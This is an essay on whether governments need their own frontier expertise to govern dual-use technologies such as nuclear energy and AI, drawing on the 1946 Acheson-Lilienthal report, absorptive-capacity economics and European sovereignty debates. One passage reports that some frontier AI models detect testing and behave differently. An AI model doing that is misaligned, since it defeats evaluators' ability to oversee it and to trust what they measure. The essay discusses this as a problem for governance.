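# Whether a state needs its own experts at the technological frontier to govern a dual-use technology

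## What the question asks, and the kinds of expertise a state can have

Governments regularly make decisions about technologies that their own officials only partly understand. An intelligence analyst may have to judge whether a foreign laboratory is making vaccines or weapons. A diplomat may have to say whether inspectors could catch a country that broke a proposed treaty, and a regulator may have to decide whether to believe a company that calls its product safe. Each learned the field from a degree, an earlier job or a briefing, and the field has changed since. People have argued since the first atomic bombs about how much expertise of its own a state needs for such decisions, and how close to the newest research that expertise has to be. The argument has resumed over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence of the day.

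### The technologies and the tasks

A dual-use technology is one whose knowledge, materials or products serve both civilian and military or otherwise harmful ends. Export law uses a narrower definition. The European Union's rules, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and their control list has ten categories, including nuclear materials, computers, lasers and marine equipment. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) found no use of the term earlier than 1993, when it appeared in a text about weapons of mass destruction. Some later writers contrast civilian with military use, and others contrast valuable research with uses that endanger public health or the environment. The wider definition suits this question better, because a government has to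 protect people from pathogens released by criminals as well as by armies. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens also warn against treating the label as a moral judgement, since it describes what a technology could do, not whether a particular use is right.

Dual-use technologies are hard to govern because the harmless and the harmful work look alike for much of the way. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which advised the US State Department, said that developing atomic energy for peaceful purposes and developing it for bombs were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". An inspector who sees a uranium plant therefore still has to work out what the owner means to do with the product and how quickly the owner could switch to another use.

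The frontier is the most advanced work that anyone is doing in a field at a given time. It may be in another country or inside a company that publishes little, so a state's best national laboratory can be well behind it.

Governing a dual-use technology consists of four tasks: judging threats, setting and enforcing rules at home, negotiating limits with other states and verifying that they are kept, and protecting the population. These tasks do not all require the same knowledge. A customs officer with a detector and a list can enforce a ban on possessing a material, but an analyst looking at an unfamiliar foreign programme has to imagine what it might be for. According to *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), some writers on AI governance argue that a government with a place in negotiations but without the technical staff to take part cannot shape the rules in its population's interest.

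Expertise is also different from information. A disclosure law can help an official who cannot judge a system for lack of access to it, but it does little for an agency that cannot interpret what it receives. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check the tool's method because it was a trade secret, but any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed it if given access. Rost argues that frontier AI models are harder to assess because some of them detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so even full access to a model's inner workings does not settle how it will act elsewhere. Rost offers this contrast as a hypothesis, based on six cases that Rost rated alone.

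Both problems can arise at once. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), without reporting duties on AI developers, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Reports alone would not be enough, because the standard tests often miss important capabilities and nobody has a reliable way to turn a test score into a level of risk. That last gap is in the science itself, so even a state with the best experts in the world would have it.

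### What the experts know, whom they work for and how recent their knowledge is

Critics who say a state "lacks expertise" may mean that its officials understand too little, that the people who do understand work for someone else, or that what the officials know is out of date. These are separate problems with different remedies.

Kinds of expertise differ first in depth of knowledge. A minister with general literacy may know that enriched uranium matters for bombs. An arms-control official may be able to argue with a centrifuge designer about whether a given plant makes sense. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists of science at Cardiff, call this interactional expertise, the ability to discuss and judge a field's work competently without being able to do it. The designer, who can build a better centrifuge, has contributory expertise, the ability to advance the field by doing its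 work. The lowest level of literacy on the Cardiff scale, as Physics World describes it, is "beer-mat" expertise, which is good for answering pub quizzes. Legislators need more than that. The training programmes for US congressional staff in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) aim to teach people which questions to ask and which answers to distrust.

The dispute is mostly about whether a state needs designers as well as officials. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that someone who has talked at length with practitioners, but never practised, can make technical judgements as well as practitioners can. If they are right, a state can do without designers of its own.

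British safety regulators have had to turn the same idea into a working rule, that a company must be an "intelligent customer", because companies on hazardous sites buy in so much of their technical work. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains in *Intelligent customer capability* that a firm hiring a contractor for a safety analysis must be able to check that the contractor is qualified and the method appropriate, ask suitable questions, and understand the limits of the result. How much capability the firm needs depends on its size and on the hazard. ONR, the regulator of Britain's nuclear industry, expects the operator of a nuclear site to keep enough competent people on its own staff to do this for any work it commissions outside. Although these rules apply to companies, a government that buys advice on a dangerous technology is in much the same position. The rules roughly indicate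 the minimum it needs, which is someone on the payroll who can tell a good analysis from a bad one.

Whom the experts work for matters as much as what they know. Domestic expertise is held by people and institutions inside a country, whether or not they work for the government. In-government expertise is held by people who work for and answer to the state. Allied governments and international bodies, such as the nuclear inspectorate of the International Atomic Energy Agency, also have expertise that a state may be able to use.

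In AI, the knowledge held by a country's firms and universities is not the state's own, though commentators often treat it as if it were. Transformer reports that many of the people who understand the technology best work for the companies with the most at stake in its regulation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the outlet that the chipmaker Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but that its revenue strategy influences their view of the rules on chip sales. Moving such people into government is expensive. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the specialists who could test AI models for the state can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

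Borrowed expertise can be hard to use. An organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge that others produce, which scholars of innovation call absorptive capacity, depends on what it already knows. A ministry with no specialists may receive a correct warning from an ally and not see why it matters.

Expertise also varies in how current it is. Ballesteros (2025), in *Learning as infrastructure*, argues that civil services still rely on technical skills that people acquire once, through education and training, and that this model belonged to a time of slower change. An official may be up to date on what a technology can do but know little about how to make it safe. In AI, knowledge of safety is behind everywhere, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes capabilities that advance rapidly while knowledge of harms and safeguards remains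 partial and late. Older knowledge is also useful. HSE counts "corporate memory", the retention of what an organisation learned from past events, as part of being an intelligent customer, and an agency can lose it through staff turnover even while its new recruits are up to date.

### Two examples from Britain

In 2023, Britain had domestic AI expertise at Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory in London, but hardly any of it was in government, which knew little about the laboratory's work. In the UK government's announcement *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth named DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among the country's contributions to AI. When he arrived that June to lead the new team, the ministry responsible for AI employed roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI,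 who had three years of it, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

Britain also shows that a government can employ good evaluators when its own firms do not lead. The team became the AI Safety Institute (2024), which had hired over 30 technical researchers after running for nearly a year. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, by July 2026 the institute had more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, and the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic were listing weaknesses it had found in their newest models. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) put the American body's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget, and described Britain as "far less celebrated for its frontier technologies".

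Britain is an imperfect example. DeepMind belongs to an American company, but its staff live in London, and the Frontier AI Taskforce said that its first recruits included former DeepMind employees. A country with no such laboratory might find hiring harder. The British evaluators also depend on companies agreeing to give them access to the models.

### Knowledge and bargaining power

A state might want to build a dangerous technology to understand it, or to gain bargaining power. The bargaining power could come from a programme it can offer to give up or a weapon that makes other states listen. Both motives are reasons to work at the frontier, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

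As early as 1946, American officials distinguished the knowledge needed to judge a plan for controlling atomic weapons from the knowledge needed to build them. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that passed the report of Barnard and colleagues to the Secretary of State. The committee's covering letter deals separately with what other countries would have to learn and what the United States would have to surrender. Delegates at the United Nations, and the legislatures that would vote on a plan, needed enough information to understand whether the proposals were workable. The committee accepted that disclosing this information might save a well-equipped nation as much as a year if it could otherwise build atomic weapons within five. The United States would share industrial know-how only when the new international agency was ready to take over production, and knowledge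 of how to construct the bomb last of all. The plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs, either when it proposed the scheme or when the agency opened. On this reasoning, a country without a bomb could know enough to judge the treaty, and the United States would keep its bargaining position while other countries decided.

A state can also exercise power without making much use of what it knows. In 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, under export controls, which it could do because the company was American. The government's own evaluators seem to have tested one of the models days earlier, but Transformer reports that their findings appear to have had little influence on the outcome.

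The United States and the Soviet Union went into arms negotiations with both the weapons and the scientists who had built them, so their successes cannot show which of the two was responsible. Cases where a state had one without the other are more informative.

### Three views, and where they part

On the frontier view, a state can govern a dual-use technology only if people under its authority work at the frontier, because people who only watch that work will learn of new dangers too late and will not know what to look for.

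On the understanding view, a state needs experts with current knowledge who can follow and test frontier work, but it does not need to build the technology itself. The experts need regular contact with the people who build it and the skill to check their claims.

The reliance view is that a state can govern with expertise borrowed from allies, firms or international bodies, or with rules that take little expertise to apply. For example, a state might ban possession of a material outright, so that a simple observable fact is enough to establish a breach. Lawyers call this a bright-line rule.

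Holders of all three views can agree that some knowledge is better than none. They part on five points:

1. How fast expert knowledge ages. If a specialist who leaves the laboratory is out of touch within months, a state needs people who are still doing the work, or at least talking daily to those who are. If the basics hold for decades, it can train officials once and refresh them now and then.
2. Whether experts at the frontier judge threats better. They may notice what outsiders miss, but they may also have careers, funding or enthusiasms that bend their judgement.
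3. Whether a state can negotiate and verify limits without building the technology. The answer may depend on whether a violation leaves a trace that an outsider can measure.
4. Whether a state can trust borrowed expertise. An ally or a company can withhold what it knows, shade it, or stop sharing it when interests diverge.
5. Whether staying current adds to the danger. Research meant for defence can spread hazardous knowledge to more people and more places, and rival governments may take it for a weapons programme and start one of their own.

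## The view that a state must work at the frontier

The classic argument that whoever controls a dangerous technology must also work on it dates from March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima. The United States needed a plan to put before the United Nations' new commission on atomic energy, and in January Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department asked a board of five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the board. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was its leading scientist. The other three were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey Bell telephone company. Their report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, although Oppenheimer was its main author, according to Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*,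 a history published by Los Alamos.

After seven weeks of study, including visits to Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, the board unanimously rejected the idea it had started with, which most people then shared: a treaty outlawing atomic weapons and a corps of inspectors to enforce it. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, which would do the dangerous work itself. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines, the refineries, the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that enrich uranium, and do the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest, mostly under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually operating power stations on material that the Authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.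 Once the plan was in full operation, no country would legally own an atomic weapon.

### Why inspectors alone would fall behind

Barnard and colleagues called atomic energy a "living art" and thought an agency that only inspected would always be late to notice changes in it. Inspectors cannot search sensibly for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. People who want to evade control will also hide the discoveries that make evasion possible. The controllers therefore have to be at least as inventive and well informed as the people they watch.

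The board used the Oak Ridge plants that separated uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs, as an example. They were enormous and used vast amounts of electricity, so an inspector who had trained there would look for big buildings and heavy power lines. The board thought such plants would probably always be bulky, but pointed out that no law of nature required it. Its caution was justified, since gas centrifuges, which later replaced this kind of plant, use a small fraction of the electricity.

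The board also doubted that an inspectorate could hire the people it needed. Auditing and looking for bad faith would offer inspectors a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The board expected the work to attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. Airlines were hiring able young people because aviation was growing and had a future, and an agency that developed atomic energy could recruit in the same way.

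Inspection would also need many people. The board reported an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors to have any real hope of stopping diversion from a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. Besides checking accounts and instruments, the inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, engineers and probably students were working. Companies would lose some of their industrial secrets, and the board expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Under the Authority, the engineers who had developed the reactors would visit licensed plants to give technical advice and would see what was going on while they were there. The board expected this to work better than any formal inspection.

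The board gave more weight to rivalry between countries than to these technical points when it rejected inspection. It argued that if every country could develop atomic energy and merely promised not to make bombs, each would suspect the others and be tempted to cheat first, and no amount of technical competence could cope with that pressure.

### Testing the argument step by step

The argument about expertise has four premises:

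1. The field keeps changing.
2. People who want to evade control will use the newest methods.
3. Inspectors can recognise only what they already understand.
4. That understanding comes only from doing the work.

If all four premises are true, an agency of control has to work at the frontier. If any of them is false, the agency may still need experts, but the argument no longer shows that it needs to build anything.

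The board accepted that the field would change, but a few facts seemed settled enough to build a control system on. It dismissed the prediction, attributed to a high official, that people would soon extract atomic energy from clay. It was overconfident on at least one point. It wrote that for the foreseeable future nobody could maintain on earth the fusion reactions that power the sun, but in 1952 the United States exploded a device that drew a substantial part of its energy from fusion. Such weapons still needed uranium or plutonium to set them off, so the fact that mattered most to the plan still held. AI has fewer settled facts of this kind. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities in software and cybersecurity that double in well under a year, for reasons that people outside the leading companies poorly understand.

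Some evaders use the newest methods, but others use familiar technology. Summerscales lists India and Pakistan among the countries that received nuclear help for peaceful purposes and later built weapons, and the suppliers understood the technology they were handing over. The board itself doubted that a new method could hide a whole programme. Getting from the mine to the bomb took so many separate, conspicuous steps that a violator who disguised one would still have to hide the others.

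In AI, this premise holds even when nobody is cheating, because companies keep their newest methods to themselves for commercial reasons. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of how it designed and trained GPT-3 in 2020, and that Google described in 2022 how computing power and data affect what a model can do. Much of the best information now stays inside the companies, so a regulator can encounter unfamiliar methods even at a firm that obeys every law.

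Inspectors need technical understanding to recognise some violations but not others. To work out the purpose of an unfamiliar laboratory, an inspector needs to know what such a laboratory could do. Recognising most violations of the board's plan would not require that kind of judgement. For example, a uranium mine opened by anyone except the Authority would be illegal whatever its owner intended. An inspector can also notice that something is wrong without being able to explain it, as when a small factory uses more electricity than its declared business could need.

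The board wanted deep knowledge above all for deciding where to draw the line between dangerous and safe activities. It expected new discoveries to move that line. Its example was the treated reactor fuel, which was unsuitable for bombs in 1946 but might not stay so. The board wrote that an agency unable to redraw the line would not deserve confidence. So the premise is sound for writing rules and judging unfamiliar cases, but much weaker for catching people who break a clear rule.

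The weakest premise is that the necessary understanding comes only from doing the work. Several passages in the board's own report count against it. When Barnard and colleagues list the advantages of the United States, they distinguish the know-how that comes only from making atomic weapons from a broad theoretical knowledge of the field. They say the theoretical knowledge enabled Americans to evaluate past performance and judge what was likely to come.

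They also thought that theoretical and descriptive facts, with almost no know-how, would be enough for delegates to the UN commission to tell whether the Americans had withheld anything important. The board's non-physicists had learned enough in a few weeks to weigh the alternatives. Even the Authority would learn much of what it knew through visits, staff exchanges and dealings with the laboratories it licensed. Such knowledge is close to what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

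The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 as a weaker substitute for the Authority, has no monopoly of dangerous work, and its inspectors do not build bombs. According to Summerscales, however, they must all train at Los Alamos on instruments for measuring nuclear material, many of which the laboratory developed. The inspectors can do their job without working at the frontier, but they rely on a weapons laboratory that does. This supports the claim that someone willing to help the inspectors must work at the frontier, which is weaker than the fourth premise.

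The board is also right that good scientists may refuse a job that consists only of checking other people's work. But an agency could address this by letting its staff do research, and most research does not come close to producing the dangerous technology itself.

The German researchers Christian Cyron and Jenia Jitsev now make the same claim about AI in the Helmholtz Association's *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*. They write that a model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and methods, which are extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out from the finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces). They conclude that only people who have built at least some frontier models can assess the risks thoroughly.

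Their premise is plausible, but it mostly supports hiring people with frontier experience rather than building a frontier model. If the training history matters, a regulator needs the history of the particular model under review, and training another model in Germany would not provide it. Builders would gain a sense of which training choices matter and which of a company's answers to distrust, but a government can hire people who already have that sense. Britain, whose government has not built a frontier model, recruited former Google DeepMind staff as evaluators.

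### From an international agency to a single state

Even a complete argument for the Authority would not show that France or Brazil needs a frontier programme, because the board was writing about one body with a monopoly on the dangerous work. To extend the argument to a single state, a supporter of the frontier view must show that the state has the same job as the Authority, watching for dangers that others may be hiding. The supporter must also show that the state can't rely on an ally, company or international body to do that job, and that a national programme will not create more danger than its knowledge removes.

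The first addition is reasonable, since every government has to judge foreign threats. The second varies from country to country. Barnard and colleagues rejected the third. They called the chances of a safe future "hopeless" if nations or their citizens carried on intrinsically dangerous work, because each programme would increase the fears that drove the others. They thought the same work would be far less dangerous if an organisation acting for every country did it, so it would be odd to cite them in support of a national programme.

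Supporters can reply that the board compared national programmes with an international monopoly, which governments have never created. Where several rivals are already building the technology, one more programme by a large power may add little danger, and the knowledge gained may justify it. This argument is weaker for a country in a region where nobody has started.

The proposed monopoly never got past the UN commission. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised two earlier presidents, to present the American proposal. Baruch added sanctions against violators and removed the Security Council veto that could have blocked them. The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the plan was in place. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb with the help of espionage at Los Alamos, rejected the plan immediately. Its counter-proposal, the Gromyko Plan, put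 disarmament before controls, and the Americans would not disarm without a way to check that others were doing the same. Oppenheimer later described Baruch's version as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The explanations they give for the plan's failure include the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, but not a shortage of expertise. The failure is therefore no evidence for or against what the board wrote about inspectors.

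### Bargaining power

The other argument for working at the frontier is that a state with nothing to offer or withhold has to accept others' terms, however well its officials understand the technology. In 1946 only the United States could offer to give up an atomic monopoly, so the debate at the United Nations began with an American plan.

Bargaining power does require something that others want, but a state can sometimes get it without working at the frontier. Barnard and colleagues planned to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar facilities within their own borders. A country with no weapons programme would have gained bargaining power by having a plant on its territory.

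The events of 1946 also show that a lead does not guarantee agreement. The United States had the largest lead any country has had in nuclear weapons, yet it failed to get the treaty it proposed. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they say became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If that is right, the Soviet bomb gave Moscow more influence over the eventual rules, which supports the case for catching up more than the case for getting ahead. But this is only one comparison, and much besides the balance of weapons changed in those 22 years.

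Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want the United States to extend its lead in AI over China. They argue that a longer lead would allow more time to manage the risks and would increase American leverage in international negotiations. They do not treat the lead as a substitute for understanding, and their proposals include separate measures to improve the government's own grasp of automated AI research and to develop technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other.

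Unlike the claim about time, the claim about leverage depends on what China wants. If the Chinese government decides, as the Soviet government did, that an agreement would lock in an American advantage, a longer lead could make it less willing to sign.

### The European dispute of 2026

Europeans make this argument while their region lags in AI development. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy on industrial AI, delivered a report on 30 November. It counted 59 notable AI models developed in the United States in 2025, 35 in China and two in Europe (including Britain), according to HuffPost Greece's *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*. If a state must work at the frontier to govern AI, hardly any government other than those of the United States and China can do so today. The European campaign to build frontier models is partly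 an attempt to change that.

The best-known advocate of this view is Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. He wrote in Le Monde that the owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire it or cut off access without notice, as happened to European users of two Anthropic models in June. He also complained that nobody had asked Europeans for their opinion, and predicted that they would end up with "second tier export versions". ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarises the column. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, also wants Europe to have its own models.

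Much of this is about prices and trade, which could worry a government even if it thought its officials were well informed. Mensch's argument about national security is more relevant to governing. *Europa y la IA* (El Español, 2026) reports his view that Europe needs models it can audit, adapt and use without restriction to protect its critical infrastructure. The newspaper's columnist replies that Mensch is hardly impartial, since Mistral sells such models. The columnist adds that smaller specialised models would serve many critical uses, that building a model does not make it safe, and that Europe would still depend on others for chips and energy. Chip suppliers could therefore keep much of the influence that model suppliers had lost.

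The columnist adds that frontier research is different from building the most powerful models, and that Europe needs the research. The knowledge argument supports frontier research much more strongly than it supports competing to sell the best model.

One answer to Mensch is that Europe can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Cyron and Jitsev object that publishers decide with each release whether to share the weights, and that nobody has shown that users can adapt an older model to match the next generation. This is a strong objection about access, but it does not show that a European model would give Europe influence, because a model gives its owner influence only if others need it. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, which its chief executive said had halved costs and performed better overall, according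 to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. A home-built model that lags behind the best still gives its country a fallback if foreign suppliers cut it off, but the country would gain little influence by threatening to withhold it.

European leaders have taken both sides. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that Europe has confused the power to make rules with the power to shape the technology. They quote a July plan in which the European Commission said that Europe must develop its own frontier AI or remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others can switch off. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. *Streit um KI-Souveränität in Europa* reports her remark alongside one by Max Junestrand,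 head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, who called building a competitive frontier laboratory now "very wishful thinking". In November, the German government announced that it would help found at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030.

Others look for bargaining power elsewhere. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of independent experts, considers both building frontier AI at home and securing guaranteed access to foreign systems. It concentrates on access because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, suggests that Europe can bargain with its industrial data and know-how. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, thinks that tying European industry to American laboratories would only increase their control over it. She also mocks the claim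 that all value depends on frontier models and that Europe is finished without them. Europe can bargain with such assets only while it can still withhold them, and industrial data is hard to take back once shared.

Computing capacity is easier to keep under control, because a data centre stays in the country where it was built. According to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026), the expert strategy would commit €100 billion to tripling Europe's share of the world's computing power to 15 per cent by 2030, partly to help Europe get access to frontier models. The reasoning resembles that behind the board's 1946 plan to spread the Authority's plants among many countries. The strategy also calls for frontier AI experts inside EU institutions, which could begin hiring them whether or not any European company ever trains a leading model.

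## The view that understanding the frontier is enough

A government that hires experts but builds nothing assumes that people can understand work they do not do. Supporters of this view can accept most of the 1946 board's argument about inspectors, but they think experts can gain the necessary understanding without doing the work. Their best evidence comes from research on how companies learn from one another, from a sociologist who tried to pass as a physicist, and from how the board educated itself.

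### How research helps an organisation learn

Economists traditionally saw research as a source of new information, which other companies could use without effort once it leaked out. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that companies also do research to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. For example, a company with its own chemists can make sense of chemistry done elsewhere.

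In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) connected this to the psychology of memory. People take in new facts by linking them to what they already know. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. An organisation also has to share knowledge internally, so one expert does little good if colleagues know too little to follow the explanation.

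Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates the 1989 formula for how much a firm learns in a given period:

$$z = M + \gamma\left(\theta \sum_{j} M_j + T\right)$$

- $z$ is the knowledge that the firm adds to its stock during the period.
- $M$ is the research that the firm does itself.
- $M_j$ is the research that another firm, $j$, does. The $\sum$ sign adds up the research of all the other firms.
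- $\theta$ (theta) is the share of the other firms' research that leaks out, from 0 if they keep everything secret to 1 if they keep nothing secret.
- $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, such as the work of universities.
- $\gamma$ (gamma) is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of the outside knowledge within its reach that it can understand and use. It also runs from 0 to 1.

The bracket contains all the outside knowledge within reach, and $\gamma$ is the share of it that the firm can use. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that $\gamma$ rises with the firm's own research, $M$, but by less and less as $M$ grows. The firm's own research therefore adds to its knowledge directly and also increases the share of outside knowledge it can use.

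An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose other organisations do 1,000 units of research in total, including 400 by the leader. Half of the total leaks out and universities add 100 units, so 600 units are available to everyone. In the example, absorptive capacity follows a curve that Dreyfus uses, $\gamma = 1 - e^{-M/d}$, where $e$ is about 2.718 and $d$ measures how hard the field is to learn. The table shows how many of the 600 units an organisation would learn.

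| Own research ($M$) | Easier field ($d = 50$) | Harder field ($d = 500$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 109 | 12 |
| 50 | 379 | 57 |
| 100 | 519 | 109 |

An organisation that does no research learns nothing from outside in either field, even if the outside knowledge doubles to 1,200 units, because $\gamma$ is zero. In practice it would learn very little rather than nothing, since staff bring knowledge from their degrees and earlier jobs. Cohen and Levinthal point out that manufacturing experience and advanced technical training also build absorptive capacity.

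In the easier field, an organisation can learn a lot without matching the leader. If it does 50 units of research, an eighth of what the leader does, it learns more than 60 per cent of what it could learn. Doubling its research to 100 units adds only about 140 more units. A supporter of the understanding view would say that governments are in this position, and that a modest research team inside the state would give them most of the benefit.

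In the harder field, the organisation would need 500 units of its own research to learn as much, which is more than the leader does. So the formula supports doing some research, but it supports doing much less than the leader only if the field is fairly easy to learn. Cohen and Levinthal list several things that make a field harder to learn: complex knowledge, findings that build on earlier ones, rapid progress, and unwritten know-how. Frontier AI has at least the first three.

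Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, criticise the formula because it assumes that a firm's absorptive capacity does not depend on how much research its rivals do. Under the formula, if outside research doubles, a team of the same size learns twice as much. Ten specialists who already spend all day reading could not do that. The formula therefore overstates how much small teams can learn in fields that are growing quickly, where governments most need help.

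Cohen and Levinthal tested their idea that research helps firms learn from outside knowledge on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977. They could not observe learning directly, so they checked whether firms spent more on research when useful outside knowledge was harder to absorb. Research managers had rated how relevant various sciences were to their industries. Firms spent more when the relevant knowledge came from basic sciences such as physics, which nobody tailors to a company's needs, than when it came from applied sciences such as metallurgy. Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences. Its effect on spending was like that of some basic sciences, and Cohen and Levinthal suggested that its rapid progress might be the reason. The results show that companies behaved as if research helped them learn, but not how much they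 learned.

### Whether this applies to governments

Cohen and Levinthal were writing about firms that wanted to apply knowledge "to commercial ends". An arms-control official or an AI regulator wants to know whether a claim is true and whether a danger is real, which may take less knowledge than making a competitive product. But a company that misunderstands its field eventually loses customers, while an agency may not discover its mistake until there is an accident or a war.

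Economists have applied the idea of absorptive capacity to whole countries. Griffith, Redding and van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, studied industries in twelve OECD countries and found that research helped them catch up technologically as well as innovate. According to Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, countries with little absorptive capacity cannot use new knowledge at the frontier and fall further behind, unless education and research policies restore that capacity. But this work is about productivity and growth. It provides little evidence about officials, because a country can have excellent companies and a ministry that cannot understand their reports.

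Cohen and Levinthal's claims about organisations probably carry over better. They argue that brief exposure to a subject is not enough, which suggests that a government cannot rely on one-day briefings. They also doubt that a firm can gain absorptive capacity just by hiring new people or consultants, because it needs staff who understand both the technology and the organisation's own problems and routines. Much the same is true of a ministry, where a specialist fresh from a laboratory may not know which decisions a minister can make, or when advice has to arrive to influence them.

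Cohen and Levinthal discuss "gatekeepers", people who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues. Many governments have a chief scientific adviser who plays this role. Cohen and Levinthal think gatekeepers work less well when a technology is changing rapidly and unpredictably, because nobody knows in advance which part of the organisation will need a given piece of news. They recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside developments. For a government, that would mean putting people who can follow AI research in the defence, health and finance ministries as well as in one central team.

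Their most worrying claim is that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, which they call "lockout". The firm no longer recognizes the signs that it should return, and catching up becomes more expensive. This is a reason for a government to start a small team early, before it is sure it needs one. Lockout need not be permanent, however. Britain's government built up its AI team quickly from 2023, partly because suitable researchers already lived in the country.

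Governments also differ from firms in their power over $\theta$, the share of other people's research that leaks out. In Dreyfus's version of the model, a firm has to take $\theta$ as given. A government can raise it by law, for example by requiring AI companies to report what they find, but it can't do this with a foreign weapons programme. If only a tenth of the research in the invented example leaked out instead of half, 200 units would be within reach instead of 600. An organisation doing 50 units of research in the easier field would then absorb about 126 units of outside research instead of 379, even though its experts were just as capable.

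### Learning a field by talking to its practitioners

The economic argument does not settle what kind of work the state's own experts should do. Collins and Evans think much of that work can be conversation when the aim is to judge technical questions.

Collins has studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, since 1972, and spent a great deal of time among them from the mid-1990s. By the end of that decade he was having the same kind of technical discussions with the physicists that they had with one another. Collins and Evans reproduce part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project with detectors four kilometres long. A disaffected LIGO scientist had argued that more basic research was needed on noise, the disturbances that can drown out a signal. Barish said that the project's 40-metre prototype had already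 reduced noise to the level required, and that the greater length of the new detectors would provide the remaining improvement.

Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement the large detectors would need to get enough light. Barish said no. He agreed that a different arrangement could introduce noise that the prototype had not revealed, but he considered this a technical problem and not a fundamental one. Collins did not win the argument, but he found a weak point in Barish's case without ever having built a detector. An AI regulator needs to be able to ask the same kind of question when a company says that its tests on a small model also apply to a large one.

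Collins and Evans explain this ability by separating a group's language from its practice. A group can't develop the language of tennis unless some of its members play, but one person can learn that language without playing. Besides vocabulary, "language" here includes a feel for which arguments matter and which objections sound silly, and a person picks it up by spending time with people who speak it. In the strongest form of their claim, someone with enough immersion could do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. They say they did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people, and were surprised when it succeeded.

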